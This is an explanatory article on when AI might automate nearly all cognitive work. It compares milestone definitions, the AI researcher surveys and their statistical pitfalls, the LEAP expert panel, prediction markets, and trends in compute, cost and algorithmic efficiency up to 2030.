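# When AI could automate nearly all cognitive work: the forecasts and the case for 2030

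## What is being forecast, and where the 2030 date comes from

Forecasts of full cognitive automation estimate when AI will be able to do essentially all cognitive work without human intervention. Cognitive work is work that needs no physical action by the worker, roughly whatever a person can do at a computer, such as writing software, drafting contracts, keeping accounts, or planning an experiment that somebody else runs. The AI has to do this work as well as skilled people do, without anyone correcting its drafts or stepping in partway through. The milestone depends only on what AI is able to do, so an AI could reach it inside one company while most offices carried on as before, even if it cost more than most employers would pay.

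Many forecasters put the date near 2030, while others say 2027 or the next century. They differ partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they use similar names for different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that definitions explain much of the apparent dispute, but that people who share a definition, an employer and data still reach very different dates.

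### The milestones and how they differ

Two of the common terms come from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes plumbing and surgery. Respondents had to ignore only aspects of work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The survey's other term, full automation of labour (FAOL), applies the same test to every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

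As defined, HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same, since little seems to remain of an occupation once machines can do every task in it. Yet respondents placed FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Their guesses include that people picture physical handling when they think of occupations but forget it when they think of tasks, and that respondents forecast adoption despite being told not to. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake about adoption when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. They also list an older definition of HLMI that is much easier to meet, under which machines need only do most professions as well as a typical person.

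Three more milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would give up its human engineers before its coding AIs if it had to choose. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Neither milestone requires skill at law or bookkeeping, but both appear in forecasts of full cognitive automation because the group expects an AI that can do AI research to produce the remaining abilities fairly soon afterwards.

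AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, a system placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. The model has no price test for TED-AI, AC or SAR, but it limits AC to 5% of the company's computing budget and SAR to 1%.

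The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls specialists and people with strong forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against 2025 performance, and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, uses a looser definition to compare individual forecasters: "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". FutureSearch acknowledges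 that the fit is "a bit of a stretch" for some of those forecasters.

| Milestone | Which work counts | Does cost count? | Capability or deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cognitive automation | Essentially all cognitive work | No | Capability |
| HLMI | Every task, physical ones included | Yes, cheaper than people | Capability |
| FAOL | Every occupation, physical ones included | Yes, cheaper than people | Capability |
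| AC | Coding at a leading AI company | Only through a computing budget | Capability |
| SAR | AI research at such a company | Only through a computing budget | Capability |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at top-expert level | Only through a computing budget | Capability |
| LEAP panel's AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Yes, up to five times human labour | Capability, in a product on sale |
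| FutureSearch's milestone | "Most purely cognitive labor" | Yes, along with speed and quality | Capability |

TED-AI and the LEAP panel's AGI come closest to full cognitive automation. TED-AI requires a higher level of skill. The LEAP definition allows the AI to leave a tenth of the tasks undone, but requires it to be on sale below a maximum price, so an AI that a company kept for its own use would not qualify. FutureSearch's threshold of "most" could be met while people still did a good deal of the work.

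Nothing in the table requires employers to use the AI. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, organisations build it into products and routines, and the effects become measurable in productivity, jobs or security. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across whole sectors. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old lag may be a poor guide to AI. Still, a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

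### From software to agency: the case of an accountant

Software-only capability is an AI's ability to do digital tasks when someone assigns them and provides the files, tools and instructions it needs. Real-world agency means being responsible for an outcome over time, while dealing with people, institutions and physical things. Four steps separate the two, and the example of an accountant at a mid-sized furniture wholesaler can illustrate them.

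The first step is the specified digital task. For example, the finance director supplies a bank statement and a ledger export and asks for a reconciliation, or asks for a depreciation schedule under a stated rule. The inputs are complete, somebody can check the answer, and the work ends when the file is returned.

A whole remote job also includes work that nobody specified. To close the month's books, an accountant may have to discover that three invoices are missing, work out that the warehouse manager has them, and write to him again when he doesn't reply. She notices that a supplier's bank details changed last week and wonders about fraud. She has to remember in March what the team agreed in November about a disputed shipment, and decide which of her nine open problems can wait. All of this happens on a screen, so it is cognitive work. A fair test of an AI replacement would be to leave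 it in the job for a year and then check whether colleagues had quietly taken over parts of the work.

The accountant also needs authority inside the organisation to release payments, sign off figures, and tell the sales director that December's revenue may not include an order that ships in January. Part of this is skill, which a capable AI could have: knowing the revenue rule and holding to it when a senior colleague pushes. The other part is permission, which an AI doesn't gain by being more intelligent. The bank has to accept its instructions, the auditor has to accept its explanations, and somebody has to answer for a wrong tax return. A forecaster could therefore be right that AI can do this work, even if a human is still signing the accounts years later.

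Physical work is the last step. At year-end someone counts the sofas in the warehouse and checks whether the damp ones have lost their value. This takes a robot, or a person with a phone who follows the AI's directions.

Full cognitive automation covers the specified tasks, the whole remote job, and the judgement that goes with authority. It excludes physical work and permission to exercise that authority. HLMI and FAOL also include physical work. The TED-AI test corresponds to the whole remote job, though three months of preparation at a large technology company could involve a lot of human setup. The LEAP threshold may be lower than it looks, because an AI could beat a very good accountant on 90% of her tasks and still be bad at following up, noticing and remembering. If those make up the other 10%, her employer would still need her.

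### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, and a headline date is one point in that distribution. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the event will have happened, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which that chance is 10% and 90%. The mode is the single most likely year.

These points can lie far apart. Take an invented forecaster at the end of 2026:

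| Period | Chance that the event falls in it | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
| 2029 | 11% | 43% |
| 2030 | 9% | 52% |
| 2031 | 7% | 59% |
| 2032 | 6% | 65% |
| 2033–2035 | 10% | 75% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | |

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, though the forecaster gives it less than a 20% chance. The cumulative probability passes 50% during 2030, so the median is 2030. The 10th percentile falls within 2027 and the 90th at the end of 2045. The median is later than the mode because the event cannot happen in the past but could be delayed by decades, which skews the distribution toward later dates. A mean date can't be calculated because the forecast includes some chance that the event never happens.

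Confusion between the most likely year and the median has caused trouble in practice. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Forecasts can also be spread over decades. For the full automation of coding, AI Futures Project lists the December 2025 forecast of Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median, so reporting only "2032" would leave out how much later he thought it could happen.

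For that reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points instead of a median. It suggests saying that researchers think automating all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to become feasible by 2048 and will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103.

The forecasts also come with conditions, which people tend to leave out when they repeat a date. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume, for HLMI but not for FAOL, that science continues "without major negative disruption". Lifland and colleagues attach "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" to their November 2026 forecast for SAR. That condition matters a lot because the same post calls for a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that timelines would lengthen if AI companies agreed to pace their work or governments stopped it. A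 forecast that assumes no slowdown would then go untested.

The LEAP panel's median date of 2050 has a different sort of condition. It applies only if most of the panel agrees, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Since a median date implies a 50% chance by that year, multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough, because the two medians may belong to different people, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" puts their forecast too early.

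### Who put 2030 into circulation

Forecasters were predicting human-level AI by around 2030 more than twenty years before ChatGPT appeared. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, according to AI Futures Project. By the spring of 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues.

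Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supplied the year 2030. In June 2025, Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reported his claim that AGI would let humanity begin colonizing the galaxy in 2030, which is more a claim about AGI's consequences than about its capabilities. A year later, he gave the forecast that people now repeat. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026), quoted him as saying that AGI might come around 2030, give or take a year.

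Hassabis has a demanding definition of AGI. The Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reports that he defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and that he sees its main value in speeding up science, ahead of automating everyday tasks. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which Kanchwala (2026) describes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. To pass, a system that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity. An AI that passed could probably also automate all cognitive work, but an AI could take over nearly all office work and still fail, since very few accountants could pass either. Hassabis does not mention cost or occupations. By October 2026 he had shortened his estimate for the arrival of AGI to two to three years.

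Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reached 2030 by a different argument. He published a case for AGI by 2030 there in March 2025, alongside a review of expert forecasts. He defines AGI roughly as AI that matches people at most knowledge work, which is closer to office work than Hassabis's definition. He argued that spending, computing power and research staff could keep growing at their recent pace until about 2030 and would then run into limits, so either AGI arrives by around then or progress slows. In his argument, 2030 marks the end of a favourable period for progress and is not a median forecast, although people often quote it as one.

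The 2030 date also appears in a reader's comment on L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, a fictional scenario that follows AI, companies and governments year by year. The reader urged governments to start planning for the point at which AI can do basically all cognitive work without human intervention, expected that point around 2030, and thought the author agreed. In the scenario, however, people still make the real strategic decisions at the start of the 2030s, because the models remain only about as good as humans at long projects with no clear measure of success. Some sceptics in its Silicon Valley object that abundant software does not make everything else abundant, and that AI cannot yet do long-range planning in the real world.

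Other readers thought this too slow. One complained that progress seemed to slow around 2030 for no stated reason, and another asked why AI companies would still not have taught their systems long-range planning by 2031. L Rudolf L replied to the first that AI research, done by AIs, does keep accelerating in the story after about 2028, but the AIs still have to run expensive experiments, and by then hardly anything else in the world is held back by a lack of intelligence.

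## What surveys and expert panels say

Most of the people who popularized the 2030 date run AI companies or study the future of AI professionally. Surveys reach many more people, including researchers who had hardly thought about the question. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of such surveys. Since 2016, it has conducted four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, asking almost the same questions each time.

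### The researchers who answered

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take its survey. For the 2023 round, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it added three conferences and a journal. The team found email addresses for 20,066 people, 92% of those who had published at the six venues the year before. In a pilot, it offered payment to about a thousand of them and nothing to another thousand. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The response rate was about 17% in 2022 and somewhat more than 15% in 2016.

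| Round | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Much later than HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first gave that year's HLMI date as 2059, and later pages give 2060. Either way, the date had barely moved in six years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart, the HLMI date moved about thirteen years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts called those months, in which ChatGPT was released, "eventful". The 2023 survey also included authors from more venues, which may account for some of the change, though the answers on extinction risk stayed much the same.

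AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so forecasts seem to have kept moving earlier. Fewer people took part than in 2023. AI Impacts mentions tens of thousands of non-respondents in 2024, which suggests that fewer than one in ten of the people it contacted answered.

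With response rates like these, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results on a forum, in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about AI's risks, so they may never have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the team writes to every author it can find and describes the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit on reaching the questions about human extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group.

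That is good evidence that alarmed researchers did not produce the extinction figure. It's weaker evidence about dates, because someone might take part out of excitement about AI's pace without being worried. According to the FAQ, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than the rest. A more representative sample would therefore have given a somewhat earlier date. Researchers with more than a thousand citations responded at 69% of the average rate. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates.

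A more basic weakness is that respondents spend little time on each forecast. The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes and also covers extinction, the preferred speed of progress, and when AI will be able to do a handful of specific tasks, so few respondents can have spent more than a few minutes on HLMI. Grace sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and treats them as rough estimates that need more careful work. She also points out that the answers vary so widely that most respondents must be far off, however accurate the group's average is.

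### From three answers to a single date

AI Impacts calculated the year 2047 from the respondents' answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of numbers, each consisting of a length of time and a probability. It turned each respondent's three pairs into a smooth curve, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

The curves come from the gamma family, which has two adjustable parameters, a shape and a scale. If F(t) is the probability on the curve that HLMI has arrived within t years, and a respondent's three pairs are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the software picks the shape and scale that make this sum as small as possible:

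(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years closely fits these answers, reaching 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

Other answers fit badly, since a curve with two parameters can't in general pass through three points. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts in 2024, found that one respondent had put 90% on an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve put 99.98% on it, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in five thousand. This happens because the sum above treats an error of five percentage points the same near 99% as near 50%, even though it is a far bigger change of opinion near 99%. Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. The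 pooled result hardly changed when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points exactly.

The method of averaging matters much more. AI Impacts takes the mean of everybody's probabilities for each year. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. If they say 20%, 95% and 99% for 2100, the mean is 71% and the median is 95%. So the mean gives higher probabilities than the median for the early years, when a few people are confident that HLMI will come soon, and lower ones for the late years, when a few people still doubt that it will come at all.

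Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The pooled 50% in 2116 therefore comes largely from averaging people who are nearly sure FAOL will have happened with people who are nearly sure it won't. The doubters' low probabilities also keep the mean from reaching 80% until 2843.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse, because a few respondents typed enormous numbers. The mean answer for how long it would take for FAOL to become as likely as not was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

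Adamczewski prefers the median of the probabilities but has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. He also treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. The pooled forecast then reaches a 50% chance in 2073. It passes 20% in 2048, but a quarter of the experts put the chance by that year below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### How the wording moves the date

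In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to either the HLMI question, which got 1,714 answers, or the FAOL question, which got 774. The two groups should therefore have held much the same views about AI, so the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 comes from the questions rather than from differences between the respondents. Nobody forecast both dates, so no respondent had to reconcile them.

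Grace and colleagues guess that the gap arises because people picture physical work or think of adoption. The questions that came before FAOL may be another cause. Respondents first forecast when machines could take over several specific occupations, including surgeon, truck driver and AI researcher. Someone who has just imagined a machine performing surgery may take "all occupations" more literally than someone who has only read "every task". Only the HLMI question assumed that science would continue undisturbed, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of seven decades.

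Within each question, AI Impacts used two wordings. Half of the respondents received probabilities and supplied the number of years, and the other half received a number of years and supplied the probability. These were the median answers in 2023:

| What respondents supplied | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
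| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Researchers asked for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability gave it an even chance by 2043, while those asked for its probability by a given year gave it an even chance by 2063. This twenty-year gap comes only from how the question was asked, yet it is larger than the thirteen-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. One likely reason is that asking for the year with a 90% chance of HLMI assumes such a year exists. A researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive has no natural answer to that question, but can easily answer 0% when asked for a probability.

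AI Impacts has known about these effects since its first round and keeps every wording in every survey. Each year's results therefore combine inconsistent answers, but the mix stays roughly the same from one round to the next. This makes the change from 2060 to 2047 better evidence than the date 2047 itself.

People who cite a date from the survey usually give only the one for the HLMI wording. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers of those six would see a date in the 2040s without learning that the same survey also produced one in the 2110s.

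Both questions include physical work. If respondents accounted for it, their date for office work alone would have been earlier, but it is impossible to tell from their answers how much earlier. The FAOL numbers suggest that physical work can greatly affect people's forecasts once they think of it.

The pooled 2023 forecast put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2031. Among the published researchers who supplied a probability for 2033, the median was 10%, but about one in seven put the chance that machines would outdo people at everything by then at 50% or more. They answered before most of the progress that persuaded today's forecasters.

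Many of them also took seriously the feedback loop on which the forecasts with the soonest dates now depend. AI Impacts asked 299 respondents about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and another 24% gave it about even odds. On a related question, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. Most researchers who answered in 2023 did not dismiss the idea of an explosion in AI progress, but they expected it to take much longer than AI Futures Project does.

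### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same group of people, a panel called LEAP. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The institute also asks members of the public its questions. LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so its answers are two and a half years newer than those that produced the 2047 date.

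In that wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AGI is to exist before 2100 and, if it does, in what year it will arrive. The panel's definition of AGI is demanding because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation and sets a maximum price. The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming AGI does arrive before 2100, experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

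Those years leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying by 0.8 puts it back:

| By the year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so a straight line between them reaches it in 2057 or 2058. On these figures, the overall chance by 2030 is below 20%, and probably far below.

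This is a rough reading of pooled answers. It works well if the panelists most confident of AGI this century also expect it soonest, which seems likely. Roughly the same panelist would then give the median answer to both questions. If the most confident panelists instead expected a long wait, the true median forecast could be quite different.

The institute's article describes its milestone in two ways. The main text compares the AI with a professional at the 90th percentile, while a footnote describes the AGI forecast as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. For an accountant, the 90th percentile is the best of ten colleagues, but the top performer might be someone whom accountants in other countries consult. A panelist using the footnote's version would be forecasting something closer to TED-AI and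 would reasonably choose a later year.

The question is about when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, so a panelist who expects the technology in 2035, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2040. Using the panel's agreement as the criterion lets the institute settle a question that no single test could, but it mixes a forecast of AI with a forecast of other experts' opinions.

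An earlier LEAP question was more problematic in this respect. It described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress, and asked panelists what share of the panel would pick each as closest to reality. The institute's report presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a probability. In November 2025 a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, objected that nobody had asked the panelists for a probability and that there was no evident way to derive one from their answers.

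The objection is right, because panels with different beliefs about rapid progress can produce the same published average. If every member of a panel believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the whole panel will recognise it if it comes, they will predict on average that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". If every member of another panel is sure that progress will be moderate, but that 23% of their colleagues will call it rapid anyway, they will also predict 23%.

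The institute accepted the point and changed its report to give the result as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in wave 8 is better in this respect because it calls for a probability. But that probability is still about the panel's agreement, and saying "experts give AGI an 80% chance" leaves that out.

The panel also forecast AI's overall effect on society by 2040, which avoids the need to define AGI. It used the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their consequences, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The last two figures add up to a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040.

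This is noticeably higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference is statistical, because the figures for society are means, which a few high estimates can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians. Panelists may also think AI could transform the world before it meets every condition in the AGI definition. An AI that did most scientific research but couldn't run a school's admissions office would fail the AGI test, yet it might still reach level 9.

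Opinions on the same scale changed slowly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the group stayed within one level of their earlier answer. One level is a wide band, equal to the difference between credit cards and electricity, but the group as a whole was not abandoning its earlier views in the spring of 2026.

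### Markets, AI staff and the public

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let anyone submit predictions, and prediction markets let traders bet on the outcome. Participants in both can revise their forecasts as soon as news arrives. In early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets' central estimates for the arrival of AGI were in the 2030s, well before the 2047 date from the researcher survey.

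The comparison is less fair than it looks, partly because the market estimates were current, while the researchers had answered in October 2023. If progress was fast in the two years between, the markets ought to show an earlier date. The events also differ. A market needs written rules that let a referee decide who has won, which favours events that are easy to check, such as a test result or a public announcement. HLMI covers every task that human workers do, which is too many for a referee to check. A system could satisfy a market's rules and still be far from able to close the furniture wholesaler's books. Market participants also choose which questions to answer, so their forecasts come from people already interested in AI timelines, a selection effect that AI Impacts works hard to avoid.

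Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Anthropic published in October 2026, compared the expectations of the company's own staff with those of American adults. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of at least four-fifths of the work they do now. Only 5% of American workers expected that of their own jobs.

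Anthropic's staff see a lot of AI at work, and many of them do the kind of work AI does best. About 59% said that a task well suited to AI takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, against 26% of American adults who use AI at work. The two groups may each be describing their own jobs accurately. An engineer who expects AI to do 80% of an engineer's work by 2030 doesn't contradict a care-home manager who expects it to do far less of hers. People who doubt that such systems can be built are also less likely to apply to Anthropic, which is trying to build them.

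Even so, the public is not especially sceptical about AI's capabilities. In the same survey, 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, as did 91% of the staff. Many people apparently find it easier to believe that AI will make such a discovery than that it will take over most of their own job. Similarly, researchers gave much later dates for FAOL, which covers whole occupations, than for HLMI. People may know their own jobs well enough to notice all the small tasks an AI would have to take on, or they may just dislike the idea. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, and neither survey answer is a forecast of full cognitive automation, since an AI that does 80% of a job still leaves a fifth of it to a person.

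### What had not happened yet

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, citing evidence that AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic. All the researcher surveys and the LEAP wave came too early to reflect that evidence, since people answered AI Impacts in 2023 or 2024 and LEAP in the spring of 2026. Their record also doesn't suggest that they had allowed for surprises of this kind. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that both AI experts and superforecasters had expected slower progress than occurred over the previous eighteen months.

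The next LEAP wave will probably give an earlier date than 2050, but how much earlier is hard to guess. The nearest precedent is the shift between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT appeared and the researchers' HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier. A shift of the same size would bring the LEAP experts' conditional median from 2050 to 2037, while reaching 2030 would require a shift of twenty years.

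## Growth in computing power, money and algorithms up to 2030

Todd's argument that growth will run into limits around 2030 is based on things people can count, such as chips, dollars and megawatts, rather than on surveys of opinion. AI companies have made their models more capable largely by using far more of these inputs every year. By 2030, training a single model could take as much power as a large city and hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware. If progress comes mainly from growing inputs, a year of fast growth is more likely to bring full cognitive automation than a later year of slow growth.

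### Effective compute and its growth

To train a model, a company runs a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model does well on its training material. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. Better methods get the same result from less arithmetic, so forecasters often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a company uses ten times as much arithmetic as before, and its new methods need a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

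The research group Epoch AI tracks these inputs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gave these rates in November:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |

Growth in training compute (first row) is roughly the product of growth in spending (second row) and improvement in chips (fourth row), since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from better chips. At the current pace, training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. If companies stopped raising their spending, the same increase would take almost six years with better chips alone.

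Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure, because researchers have to work out how much computation an old method would have needed to match a new model. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a language model of a given quality halves about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a plausible range of about 1.8-fold to 5-fold. Some later estimates exceed tenfold, but they mostly measure how little computation a developer needs to match an existing model, which is easier than building a better one. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, or slightly more than one factor of ten.

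### What a falling price changes

The definition of full cognitive automation sets no price limit, but those of HLMI and the LEAP panel's AGI do, so their dates also depend on the cost of running a finished model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did so for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of a given score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but less than fivefold a year two years later.

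Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely with the method used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted the posted prices of 3,208 models for quality and found that they fell by about half in a year. Much of the difference from the 13-fold figure is probably because Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models work through so much more text before they answer.

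Suppose an AI could do everything the furniture wholesaler's accountant does, but at fifty times her cost. The LEAP definition allows up to five times, so the price would have to fall tenfold. That would take about eleven months at Roodman and Bye's rate and a little over three years at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, but it would never happen if the price of a finished task stayed flat. Of these measures, the price of a finished task is the closest to what an employer pays, though even it may leave out some costs. One reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out that real work also needs retries, checks and a person to sign off before the output is used, and expected the cost of these steps to fall much more slowly.

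### The limits on growth

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, projects that the largest model of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations to train, a thousand times as many as the leading models of 2025. Epoch AI examined the likely obstacles and saw no compelling reason for growth to stop before then. The projection is holding up so far. The highest estimate in Our World in Data's chart of Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. At fivefold growth a year, a model would reach 10²⁹ in the second half of 2029. However, about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest.

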